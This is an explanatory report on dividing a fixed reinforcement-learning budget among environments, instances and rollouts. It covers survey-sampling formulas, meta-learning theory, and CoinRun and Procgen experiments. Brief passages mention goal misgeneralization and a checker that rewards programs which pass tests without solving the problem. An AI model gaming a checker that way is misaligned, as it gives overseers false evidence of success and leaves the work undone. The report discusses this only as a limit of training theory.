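# Few Environments or Many: Dividing a Fixed Training Budget When Training General Agents

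## What a training budget can be spent on

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an *agent*, by trial and error. The agent acts in some setting, receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, compares this with teaching a dog to sit by rewarding the right behaviour. Engineers have trained game players and walking robots this way, and more recently language models that solve mathematics problems or operate software. Practice takes time and money, so whoever runs the training has to decide how many tasks the agent will practise and how many attempts it will get at each.

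### How training works

An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in an observation and gives a probability for each possible action. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task. In a maze, a rollout starts at the entrance and ends when the agent finds the exit or runs out of time. For a language model, it may be one written answer to one problem. After a batch of rollouts, the learning algorithm makes an *update*, adjusting the network's weights to make actions that led to more reward more probable. Training alternates between rollouts and updates, often thousands of times.

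*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of reinforcement learning that is common for language models. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two answers out of eight are correct. The average is 0.25, so the correct answers score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, and the update makes the model more likely to write answers like the two correct ones. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem in that round.

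Many papers, especially older ones, call each level of a game an environment. Lyle, for instance, illustrates "multi-environment" generalization with levels from one game. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate the game from the level. They treat the game as a collection of cases, and a random seed or list of parameters selects one for the length of an attempt. From here on, *environment* means a program with its own rules, actions and reward, such as one game or one type of puzzle. An *instance* is one concrete case that an environment produces, such as a level in a game, a problem for a language model, or a scene or room for a robot. Many environments use *procedural generation*, in which a program makes instances with random choices, so a new instance requires little more than a new random seed.

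An agent can earn high reward on its training instances by memorizing them, so researchers also test it on instances held out of training. The *generalization gap* is performance on the training instances minus performance on the unseen ones. It is a poor measure on its own because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, an agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero. The test is *in-distribution* if the unseen instances come from the same source as the training instances, such as more levels from the same generator, and *out-of-distribution* if they come from a different one, such as the real world after training in a simulator.

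### Five things to buy

A new environment is usually the most expensive option, because a person or program has to supply new rules, new actions and a way of checking whether the agent succeeded. New instances of an existing environment are cheaper because they reuse its rules and checker. More rollouts on the same instance require only the agent's time, and more updates on existing rollouts require only the computation for the updates. The budget can also go toward a larger model, which needs more computation for each rollout and update, so a fixed amount of computation allows fewer of them.

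Other work studies this last trade-off specifically. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits curves for the best model size at each level of computation in two procedurally generated games, Starpilot and Craftax. The curves predicted the results of training runs up to a hundred times larger. In Craftax, though, the best model size did not steadily increase or decrease as computation grew.

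Collecting more rollouts on an old instance is different from making more updates on old rollouts, though the two are easily confused because both look like "repeating the data". More updates on stored rollouts resemble a second pass over the data in ordinary supervised learning, which presents the same examples with the same labels. They have the added drawback that the stored behaviour came from an earlier policy and becomes more outdated as the agent changes. When the agent acts in an old instance again, it chooses its actions partly at random and its policy has changed since the last visit, so the new rollout can contain mistakes and successes that no earlier one did.

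Additional rollouts per instance matter most when the instance is hard. If an agent solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, eight rollouts have about an 8% chance of containing a success, and sixty-four have about a 47% chance. The extra rollouts can therefore give the algorithm a success to learn from where it previously had none. They do not stop the agent from memorizing the instance, however, because a maze still has the same walls and a mathematics problem still has the same answer.

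### The arithmetic of a fixed budget

If every environment gets the same number of instances, and every instance the same number of rollouts, then

total rollouts = environments × instances per environment × rollouts per instance.

With the total fixed, raising one factor means lowering another. Here are four ways to divide 64,000 rollouts:

| Environments | Instances per environment | Rollouts per instance | Different instances in all |
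|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 64 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 800 | 8 | 8,000 |
| 100 | 80 | 8 | 8,000 |
| 100 | 640 | 1 | 64,000 |

The two middle rows have the same number of instances and the same number of rollouts per instance. They differ only in how many environments the instances come from, so each environment gets 6,400 rollouts when there are ten environments and 640 when there are a hundred.

Training can spread the rollouts for each instance over several passes through the training set. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) writes the total number of rollouts for a language model as B = KMN, where K is the number of passes, M the number of problems and N the number of rollouts per problem in each pass. Sixty-four rollouts on a problem could all come from one pass, or from eight passes with eight rollouts each, in which case the model changes between passes.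 The *reuse factor* is the number of times training uses each unique instance when the total amount of training is fixed.

Other formulas don't show the reuse factor separately. Cheng and colleagues write the total as problems per batch × rollouts per problem × number of updates, so a problem that comes up in ten batches counts ten times. Their easier set has about 6,000 problems. At 32 problems per batch, 1,500 updates would go through it about eight times. The same total could have covered 48,000 different problems.

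Experiments have to fix some parts of the training budget while varying others. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) train language models to use tools. One of their settings has 256 environments, an average of 1,000 tasks in each, and 8 rollouts for each pairing of task and environment, or about two million rollouts in total. When they add environments, they keep the number of pairings at 256,000, so the model gets less practice in each environment. The main experiments in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) also fix the total, so if a large collection of environments gives poor results, the cause may simply be too little practice in each. A second set of runs therefore gives every environment 256 training samples and lets the total grow, from 10,240 samples with 40 environments to 40,960 with 160. Success still fell in the largest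 collection, so too little practice in each environment cannot be the whole explanation.

### What is scarce

The best division depends on which resource runs out first. With a physical robot, that resource is attempts. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, note that reinforcement learning often needs hundreds of thousands or millions of samples, which could take thousands of hours on real hardware, and that random exploration can be dangerous there. A simulator avoids much of this time and danger, but running it takes computation. A language model answering single questions may need no simulator. It writes its own training data, so Cheng and colleagues treat the computation used to write answers as the main constraint.

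When an agent has to operate software, the scarce resource may be the labour needed to build environments for it to practise in. He et al. estimate the cost of automating this work at about $4.10 for a new environment, $0.18 for a new task and $0.02 for a new rollout. In their experiments, adding tasks improved results at about the same rate as adding structural variants of an environment (for example, the same code repository or app with different tools or rules). But a variant costs 23 times as much as a task, so tasks give more improvement per dollar. An entirely new repository, app or website helped more than either, and they calculate that it remains the best purchase until it costs roughly $40. They add that a repository with working tests plausibly costs more than that. A laboratory with cheap engineers and expensive chips could reasonably make the opposite decision from the same learning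 curves.

### How many, and how different

The number of training instances doesn't measure how much they differ. A driving game could generate ten thousand tracks without a single wet road. Kirk and colleagues treat the number of instances and the range of each factor that varies among them as separate choices. If an environment accepts only a random seed, the experimenter can control only the number. If it exposes its settings, the experimenter can also choose the range of each one and whether they vary independently. If the exit is green in every training maze, adding more such mazes cannot show the agent that the exit and its colour are different things. This can lead to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

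Counting environments presents the same problem. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers use "environment scaling" for three different activities: collecting more rollouts, writing more tasks under the same rules, and building new sets of rules. They count two programs as one environment if an agent could not tell them apart by acting in them and observing the results, even if the code is very different. A mechanical test used by He and colleagues instead compares the tools, the state format, the rules by which the state changes, and the checker. A new random seed changes none of these, so it only adds another instance of the same environment.

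*Domain randomization* is the best-known way of choosing a range on purpose. The agent trains on instances drawn at random from a fixed distribution, usually of simulator settings, in the hope that the real world will look to it like one more variation. Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects on a table using only crude simulated pictures. They randomized many features of each picture, including the textures, the lights, the camera position, and the number and shape of distracting objects. The network then located objects in real photographs to within about 1.5 cm on average.

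That network learned from labelled pictures, not from reward, but one of the tests clearly shows why number and variety need to be counted separately. Tobin and colleagues kept 10,000 training pictures, all with random object positions, and reduced the number of different textures and lighting conditions. Accuracy on real photographs dropped markedly when there were fewer than 1,000 textures. With 1,000 textures, training on 10,000 pictures worked about as well as training on 1,000. The additional 9,000 arrangements of objects added very little because the network lacked variety in appearance.

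For robot movement, the randomized settings are usually physical, such as mass, friction, motor strength, sensor noise and delays. Wider ranges are not always better. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained across very different physics may move cautiously even on the normal robot, losing speed and precision, and that implausible combinations of settings can teach it the wrong lessons. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a range that contains the true value may still be of little use if training almost never samples near that value. One remedy is to start with narrow ranges and widen each one as the agent masters it.

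Adding more instances also cannot supply every kind of variation. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, observe that domain randomization can vary only the settings a simulator exposes, and only through the simulator's own equations. A simplified motor model, for example, will never produce certain kinds of friction, whatever its settings. They therefore introduced a different kind of variation by replacing the randomized settings with a small neural network that disturbs the forces at the robot's joints and gets new random weights in every episode. Policies trained this way coped better with unfamiliar conditions, both in simulation and on a 100-kilogram humanoid.

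### The exchange rate

In 2021 DeepMind presented XLand, a system that trained agents on a huge range of procedurally generated 3D worlds and games. In response, Alexander Meulemans, David Lindner and Florian Dorner proposed measuring how the computation needed for good generalization grows with the complexity of the problem. They suggested using one training algorithm throughout, varying problem complexity, model size, computation and the number of samples, and recording what it takes to reach a fixed level of performance on unseen cases.

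Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner started by counting possible policies. If an agent must pick one of A actions for every combination of S states and G games, there are A^(S×G) policies. Four actions, ten states and three games already give 4^30, about a billion billion. They expected this to overstate the difficulty badly, since a neural network treats similar states and games alike, although giving the agent a memory increases the count. They wanted experiments to find the real relationship, and proposed simple two-dimensional worlds for researchers without DeepMind's resources.

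Commenting on the proposal, the essayist Gwern asked for the "exchange rate" between the diversity of problems and the number of samples, which is closer to the question of how to divide a budget. Gwern suggested generating many tiny random programs, training models on sequences from varying numbers of them, and measuring how much more data a model needs to make up for having seen fewer programs. Gwern acknowledged that nobody had a good definition of diversity. Kirk and colleagues raised much the same question for reinforcement learning, asking whether there is a best trade-off between new samples and new instances, given the resources each requires.

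Let P(m, n) be performance on unseen cases after training with m environments and n rollouts in total, with the number of environments as the measure of diversity. The exchange rate is the number of rollouts that one more environment can replace without changing performance, (∂P/∂m) / (∂P/∂n). If returns diminish smoothly, the budget is best divided where this rate equals the price of an environment divided by the price of a rollout. At the prices He and colleagues report, an environment costs as much as 205 rollouts, so another environment is worth buying as long as it replaces more than 205 rollouts.

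## What theory says about splitting a fixed budget

To use the exchange rate, we need to know how performance changes with more environments and with more rollouts. No one has a general formula that covers neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Statisticians have an exact answer to a simpler question with the same kind of budget, and learning theorists have worked out several cases in between.

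### Estimating an average

Suppose a health ministry wants to know what share of women use contraception. It can interview a few women in each of many villages, or more women in each of fewer villages. Reaching each village costs money, but neighbours tend to give similar answers, so a twentieth interview in one village usually adds less information than a first interview in another. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, calculate the best number of interviews per location with a formula from Cochran's 1977 textbook on sampling.

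Now put environments in place of villages and rollouts in place of interviews. The aim is to estimate an agent's average score over a very large collection of environments, using N of them with k rollouts in each. Let V_between be the variance of the agent's true average score from one environment to another, and V_within the variance of single rollouts inside one environment. The expected squared error of the estimate is

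V_between/N + V_within/(Nk).

More rollouts in the same environments shrink only the part with V_within, while new environments shrink both parts. If an environment costs c_e to set up and a rollout costs c_s, the budget is C = N(c_e + k·c_s). Solving for N and substituting gives

error = (V_between + V_within/k) × (c_e + k·c_s) / C.

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two quantities that depend on k. V_between·c_s·k grows with k, because money spent on repeats is no longer available for environments. V_within·c_e/k shrinks with k. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, so the best number of rollouts per environment is

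k* = √[(c_e/c_s) × (V_within/V_between)].

The budget C has dropped out. A larger budget buys more environments and leaves the number of rollouts in each one unchanged.

Suppose the budget is 10,000 units, a rollout costs 1 unit, and V_within is four times V_between. If a new environment also costs 1 unit, k* is 2, and the budget covers about 3,300 environments. If a new environment costs 205 units, the ratio implied by the prices He and colleagues report, k* is about 29, and the budget covers about 43 environments. Moderate departures from k* raise the squared error only modestly. In the expensive case, using 10 rollouts per environment would raise it by about 13% and using 100 would raise it by about 19%, while using just one would nearly quadruple it.

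In Aliaga and Ren's survey data, women in the same location gave about equally similar answers in Cambodia and in Togo, but adding a location cost as much as 10 interviews in Cambodia and 52 in Togo. The best number of interviews per location is 20 for Cambodia and 47 for Togo. When new locations are nearly free, the formula can give a k* below 1. *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (2025), a set of lecture notes, recommends taking one sample from each location in that case. For an agent in a procedurally generated game, that would mean a new level for every rollout.

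But the formula is for estimating an average, and the agent in it never learns, so it is the right tool for deciding how to test a finished agent. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) arrive at a similar split for language models trained on problems with checkable answers. They bound how far a model's true average reward can fall below its measured reward on the training problems. One part of the bound shrinks like 1/√m, where m is the number of problems, and the other like 1/√(mn), where n is the number of answers sampled per problem. These match the square roots of the two parts of the survey formula. Sampling more answers per problem soon stops helping, because only adding problems shrinks the first part. But n counts answers sampled from the finished model to measure it, so this bound doesn't give the best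 number of rollouts for training either.

### Learning from many small tasks

Cioba, Bromberg and colleagues (2021), in *How to Distribute Data across Tasks for Meta-learning?*, study how to divide a fixed budget of labelled examples in meta-learning, where a model trains on many small tasks so that it can later learn a new one from a few examples. A task corresponds to an environment and a labelled example to a rollout, although the model only predicts labels and never acts.

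Cioba and colleagues use MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which searches for good starting values for a model's parameters. For each training task, MAML begins at the shared starting values and adjusts the parameters in one or more steps using the task's training examples. It then measures the error on separate validation examples from the same task and shifts the starting values to reduce that error. Cioba and colleagues give every task as many validation examples as training examples. If task i has n_i of each, the total budget for m tasks is b = 2(n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m).

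For a fixed set of tasks, Cioba and colleagues prove that giving each task the same number of examples is a local extremum of the expected test loss if swapping two tasks' allocations never changes that loss. This extremum could in principle be the worst split nearby, but it is the best split overall if evening out the allocations of any two tasks never increases the loss. Diminishing returns are enough to meet this second condition. When the tasks are all alike, then, the remaining choice is how many to use, subject to m × n = b/2.

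To answer that, they use mixed linear regression, which is simple enough to solve. Each task has its own p hidden coefficients, and a label is the weighted sum of p inputs plus random noise of size σ. The coefficients vary across tasks around a common average with a spread of ν, and the inputs have a spread of λ. The size of MAML's correction step is α. When the budget is large and α is small, the test loss has a single minimum at n* = C·p training examples per task, where the constant C does not depend on the budget.

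The reason is much the same as in the survey formula. To a first approximation, the part of the loss that the allocation affects equals 1/b times a quantity that depends on n and p. Doubling the budget halves this part at every n, so the same n still minimizes the loss and the additional examples should go to new tasks.

For small steps, Cioba and colleagues also give the constant explicitly:

n* ≈ [2(1 + σ′²/ν²)]^(1/3) × α′^(4/3) × p, with α′ = λ²α and σ′ = σ/λ.

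Their experiments use σ = ν = 0.2, α = 0.3 and p = 128. With λ = 1, the bracket is 4, whose cube root is about 1.59, and 0.3^(4/3) is about 0.20. Multiplying the two by 128 gives about 41 training examples per task. With another 41 for validation, each task uses 82 examples, so a budget of 50,000 covers about 610 tasks and a budget of 100,000 about 1,220. The figure of 41 is rough because the formula assumes a small α′ and omits a remainder of order α′^(5/3). At α′ = 0.3, α′^(5/3) is still two thirds as large as the α′^(4/3) that the formula keeps.

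Unlike the survey model, Cioba and colleagues' model counts only examples against the budget, so adding a task uses none of it. In the survey formula, if adding a location cost nothing, the best design would be one interview per location. Here the best allocation is still dozens of examples per task, because MAML has to take a useful correction step within each task, and a step based on two or three examples is mostly noise. Indeed, n* in this model shrinks to zero as the step size does. If adding a task also used some of the budget, the best number of examples per task would be even higher.

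The pattern held up reasonably well outside linear regression. Cioba and colleagues trained a small image network on tasks that each required sorting pictures into five classes. On the CIFAR-FS dataset, the best number of examples per class was about 20 for small budgets and settled near 7 for large ones. On mini-ImageNet, it started near 5 and settled near 10. The accuracy curves were noisy and flattened as the budget grew, so a moderately wrong choice lowered accuracy only slightly. In a third test, a network learned to predict points on sine waves of varying height and phase, and the best number of points per task levelled off at about 150.

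### Hard tasks and easy tasks

Harder tasks need more examples each, at least when the model trains on nothing else. In the formula, doubling the label noise σ from 0.2 to 0.4 raises n* from 41 to about 55, so the same 50,000 examples cover about 450 tasks instead of 610. Cioba and colleagues made image tasks harder either by giving 20% of the pictures a wrong label or by drawing all five classes from one broad category, such as animals. Both changes lowered accuracy and raised the best number of examples per class.

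Cioba and colleagues found that a mixed training set worked slightly better when easy tasks got more examples than hard ones. They trained on 333 easy and 333 hard tasks with a total of about 50,000 examples, varied only how each pair of easy and hard tasks shared 30 examples per class, and measured accuracy on an equal mixture of both kinds. Their explanation is that skills learned on easy tasks carry over to hard ones, and that easy tasks teach those skills with fewer examples. The difference was small and the experiment used a single dataset, so it is weak support for any general rule. It does show that the best allocation for a task can depend on what else is in the training set.

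### Does the best amount per task stay fixed?

Other theoretical models give a different answer about how to use a larger budget. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) studies models that learn a new task from examples in their prompt. Its error bound for T training tasks with N samples each includes terms that shrink like T^(−1/s) and N^(−1/(d_x+d_y)), where d_x and d_y are the dimensions of the inputs and outputs. Adding more tasks does not reduce the second term. If the budget is T × N, minimizing the sum of the two terms requires increasing both T and N as the budget grows.

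*Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of similar form for reinforcement learning agents that learn from stored rollouts and cannot collect new ones. The data come from n environments, drawn independently from one distribution, with K rollouts in each. The agent must then act in new environments without further practice. Its shortfall, compared with the best single policy for the whole distribution, is at most on the order of 1/√n + 1/√K. If the two terms have equal weight, the best division of 10,000 rollouts is 100 environments with 100 rollouts each. For 40,000 rollouts it is 200 environments with 200 each, whereas under the survey formula all the additional rollouts would go to new environments.

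The two results differ because errors cancel in only one of them. In the survey, an overestimate in one village offsets an underestimate in another, so more villages reduce both kinds of error. The algorithms of Wang and colleagues are deliberately pessimistic. They estimate how well a policy would do in each environment, then subtract an allowance for uncertainty. Every allowance lowers the estimate, so the allowances don't cancel when averaged over more environments. Ordinary reinforcement learning is closer to the survey, because it averages its updates over many rollouts and random errors offset each other. However, neither proof covers ordinary reinforcement learning, and the result of Wang and colleagues is an upper limit on the error, which may be much smaller.

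Several of these theories agree that each environment needs some minimum amount of data. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives such a minimum for classifying data from E sources, called domains. Each domain needs A/E + μ samples, where A and μ depend on the required accuracy and the complexity of the classifier. Adding domains reduces the number of samples needed from each one, but never below μ, so the total, A + μE, rises with every domain added. Zheng derives this from an upper bound on the error, so it is the amount of data needed to guarantee the required accuracy, and a classifier might need less in practice.

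### Covering the right directions

The theory so far assumes that all training tasks are equally useful. A separate line of theory concerns what the training tasks must have in common with the new one and how they must differ from each other. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, consider T training tasks with n₁ examples each, followed by a new task with n₂ examples. Every input consists of d numbers, but the answers depend on only r combinations of them, called features. All tasks use the same features but with different weights.

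Learning the new task from scratch gives an error of about d/n₂, in units of the label noise. If the model first learns the features from the training tasks, the error falls to about

dr/(n₁T) + r/n₂,

leaving out constants and logarithms. With 1,000 inputs, 10 features and 2,000 examples of the new task, the error from scratch is about 0.5. A hundred training tasks with 5,000 examples each bring it down to about 0.025. Fifty tasks with 10,000 examples each would do equally well, because only the product n₁T appears. Du and colleagues do need at least 2r training tasks and considerably more than d examples in each.

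Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, prove a similar bound in which only the total number of training examples matters. Their method can recover the shared features even when each task has too few examples to be solved on its own. In such a setting, a designer could divide the data among many tasks, with very few examples in each, without losing much.

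Both results depend on a condition called task diversity. Each task's r weights can be pictured as an arrow in a space with r directions. The arrows of the training tasks must together reach every direction, and Du and colleagues require them to do so fairly evenly. Tripuraneni and colleagues note that if the arrows reach only r − 1 directions, the examples contain no information about the last feature, so no method can recover it, however many examples or tasks of the same kind the designer adds.

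Suppose a household robot has to learn to handle objects whose weight and fragility both matter. A thousand training tasks in which only weight affects the outcome would teach it nothing about fragility. Ten tasks, five for each feature, could teach it about both. Tobin and colleagues' experiment with textures is a practical example.

Du and colleagues add a similar condition that the training inputs must vary in every direction in which the new task's inputs vary. Their error bound grows as the training inputs vary less in those directions. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (2020) extends the idea of task diversity beyond linear models. Training on very similar tasks still reveals only a small part of the shared features, which makes the error bound for a new task worse.

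Without such structure, the number of training tasks, T, limits how low the error can go. Earlier theory assumed only that all tasks come from the same distribution, and its error bound shrinks like 1/√T. Du and colleagues explain that for some problems that fit this assumption, no method can improve on that rate, even with unlimited examples of every training task. A designer therefore needs many training tasks unless they know that a few features underlie all the tasks, in which case they can pool data from a modest number of well-chosen ones.

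For some models, theorists can separate the number of tasks needed from the number of examples in each. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) analyses the type of network behind language models, on tasks that share a small set of r relevant directions. The number of training tasks that is enough grows in proportion to r, but the number of examples per task depends only on how strong the signal is compared with the noise. Making the family of tasks more varied thus calls for more tasks and no more practice on each. (Experiments with transformers have also found sharp thresholds in the number of tasks, which a later section covers.)

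Versions of these results now exist for reinforcement learning. *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (2025) attributes the benefit of training on several tasks together to the model's feature extractor, which converges faster because it receives samples from every task. *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves guarantees for agents that explore several tasks whose rewards share a low-dimensional structure. Both papers assume that the shared structure exists. Pooling does not help an agent learn features that only one environment needs.

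### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that every sample carries some information, but an agent may learn almost nothing from a hard environment until it first succeeds. Returns on practice can then increase before they diminish, and the argument for splitting a budget evenly fails. If ten hard environments each require 100 rollouts to produce a first success and the budget is 500, giving each environment 50 could teach the agent almost nothing, while giving 100 to each of five would produce some successes to learn from.

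Wang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the stored rollouts already explore each environment well. Their bound depends heavily on that assumption. In the linear case, the part of the error due to limited data scales as 1/√(cK), where c measures how well the rollouts cover the least-explored kinds of situation. If coverage is a hundred times thinner, the same guarantee requires a hundred times as many rollouts.

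An agent also generates its own data, so what it learns in one environment changes what it sees in the next. An agent that has learned to open doors in simple mazes will reach rooms in harder mazes that it would otherwise never have entered. The value of a rollout therefore also depends on the order of training, which a formula with only the number of environments and the rollouts in each leaves out. This effect may also strengthen the case for easy tasks that Cioba and colleagues found in their mixture, since early successes would improve both the agent's skill and its later data.

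Adding environments can even do harm if the learner cannot tell them apart. Wang and colleagues prove that when stored rollouts from several environments are mixed without labels, they look exactly like rollouts from a single average environment. In the mixed data from their two-environment example, two actions always earn a reward of 1 and a third always earns 0. But each of the first two earns that 1 only in the environment where it was recorded. An agent that trusts the mixed data earns 0 on average, whereas one that always takes the third action earns 0.5. Their proof applies to agents that choose an action from the current state alone. An agent with memory might work out from its first few steps which environment it is in.

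Finally, these models assume that the training signal is right on average. Labels may be noisy, but the noise has no preferred direction, and more data averages it out. Rewards in reinforcement learning can be wrong in a consistent way, for instance when a checker accepts a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. In the survey formula, an error of size β that every environment shares adds β² to the total:

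V_between/N + V_within/(Nk) + β².

No choice of N or k reduces β². If the mistakes instead vary between environments with no common direction, they become part of V_between, and adding environments averages them out.

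## Experiments that vary the number of levels, scenes or rooms

The theories disagree about how to split a larger budget, and none of them gives numbers for a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, so those numbers have to come from experiments. Researchers usually fix the total amount of training, vary only the number of instances it is divided among, and test each agent on instances it has never seen. The first large-scale experiments of this kind used video games, where generating new levels takes almost no effort. Later experiments were in robotics, where someone has to travel to each new room and set up equipment.

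### CoinRun

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a platform game called CoinRun to measure how many levels an agent needs. A character starts at the far left of each level and earns one fixed reward for collecting the coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the attempt. The game generates levels procedurally, so the experimenters could choose exactly how many levels to give each agent.

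The study trained nine agents for 256 million steps each, where a step is one action. Eight agents trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. The ninth got a new level in every attempt, about two million in total. Each level therefore received an average of 2.56 million steps in the smallest set, 16,000 in the largest fixed set, and about 128 when levels never repeated. The study ran each experiment five times with new training sets and used two networks, a small one with three image-processing layers and a deeper one called IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

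| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| New level every attempt | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly every training level but failed on a third of new ones. With an unlimited supply of levels and the same number of training steps, success on new levels was 23 percentage points higher for the small network and 32 points higher for the deeper one. Most of the deeper network's gain came from the first few thousand levels, and it improved by less than two points between 4,000 and 16,000.

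The deeper network also did slightly better with 500 levels than the small one did with 4,000. A better network can thus make up for having far fewer levels, although it needs more computation per step, so the two runs did not use the same amount of computation. Cobbe and colleagues also improved results with 500 levels by using standard methods against memorization. They penalized large weights, covered random patches of the screen, and made the agent's actions more random, which helped most. The number of levels needed therefore depends on the network and the training method, even within one game.

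The number of training levels an agent needs to generalize also varies by game. In RandomMazes, the agent has to find a goal while seeing only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it. The mazes look much simpler than CoinRun levels, but an agent trained on 16,000 of them solved 99% of its training mazes and only 87% of new ones. The gap closed at about 128,000 training mazes. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) puts the requirement at about 1,000 levels for MiniGrid, a set of simple grid tasks.

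A harder version of the game, CoinRun-Platforms, scatters several coins across a larger level, so the agent has to explore. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on it for two billion steps. The score on new levels rose with each increase in the number of training levels, from 2.2 with 100 levels to 15.9 with unlimited levels. The score on the training levels fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then climbed to 16.0 with unlimited levels. The next section discusses whether this dip is a case of "double descent". An agent trained on unlimited levels therefore scored higher on new levels than an agent trained on 100 levels scored on those same 100, even though the second agent had practised each one for 20 million steps.

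CoinRun-Platforms provides some evidence that variety can help well before training converges. With unlimited levels, training took about six billion steps to converge, at a score of about 20, but the unlimited supply was already the best choice at two billion steps.

### Sixteen games

Results from three games at one laboratory are weak evidence for a general claim. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes a revised CoinRun. The others include mazes, a space shooter, a game about digging for diamonds and a heist game. They trained separate agents for each game on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with four runs per setting. Every agent trained for 200 million steps, so each level received an average of 2 million steps in the smallest set and 2,000 in the largest.

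Agents strongly overfitted small sets of training levels in almost every game, and closing the generalization gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, the return on the training levels also rose with the number of levels once the set was large enough. In supervised learning, training performance often falls as the training set grows, because a larger set is harder to fit.

Cobbe and colleagues credit this rise to an implicit curriculum. Levels vary a lot in difficulty, so a large random set contains many easy ones. The agent can learn a skill in an easy level, such as jumping a gap, and then use it in a hard level that it could not have solved from scratch.

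They did not test this explanation directly, for example by removing the easy levels from a large set. But in eight of the games, they trained agents on a single level where random play almost never reaches a reward. After 200 million steps, the average return was zero in all eight, because the agents never had a first success to learn from. The same number of steps spread over many levels produces competent agents in these games.

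Researchers had long trained agents on Atari games, which always present the same challenges in the same order. Cobbe and colleagues reproduced this setup in another experiment. Each attempt began at level one, moved to the next level only after a success, and ended at the first failure. Agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. Their training scores rose steadily, but when the researchers shuffled the order so that unfamiliar levels came up, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

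Larger networks helped in Procgen, as they had in CoinRun. Cobbe and colleagues compared the small network with three sizes of IMPALA, the largest with about 16 times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger networks learned faster on unlimited levels and generalized better after training on 500. The small network almost completely failed to train. A designer whose model is too small may therefore see little benefit from varied levels and wrongly conclude that the levels are at fault.

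### One point on the curve

A single Procgen run takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor, and a full sweep needs many runs for each of 16 games. Cobbe and colleagues considered this impractical as a routine test, so they recommended fixed settings of 500 levels at the hard difficulty, or 200 levels and 25 million steps at the easy one. Researchers widely adopted the easy setting. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it, and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) calls training on the first 200 levels the standard protocol. These studies compare algorithms at a single number of levels, so they add little about how to choose that number.

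Recent work has also checked what the generalization gap measures. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained agents on 200 levels of eight Procgen games and compared them with an agent that acts at random on the same levels. After 8 million steps, the agents for the heist game scored 2.88 on new levels and the random agent 3.15, a difference within the noise. Longer training, up to 25 million steps, raised the score on the training levels to 6.94, well above the random agent's 3.54 there, but did not move the score on new levels. In this game, then, the extra practice taught the agents their 200 levels and nothing that carried over. (The longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game, so the number of steps was not the only change.)

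Keshari also found that the score can depend heavily on how the tester picks actions. In the digging game, the same network scored 5.93 on new levels when its actions were drawn at random according to the policy's probabilities, and 0.60 when it always took the most probable action. The random agent scored 1.17. This does not undermine the Procgen curves, because the Procgen code draws actions at random on both training and test levels. But it is risky to compare the gap between training and test scores across papers that pick actions differently.

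### Rooms where people have to carry the equipment

Most of the comparable robot experiments use imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy a person's actions from demonstrations of a task, without rewards or practice of its own. The budget therefore consists of demonstrations instead of rollouts. Researchers in this field call each room an environment, but in this report it counts as an instance.

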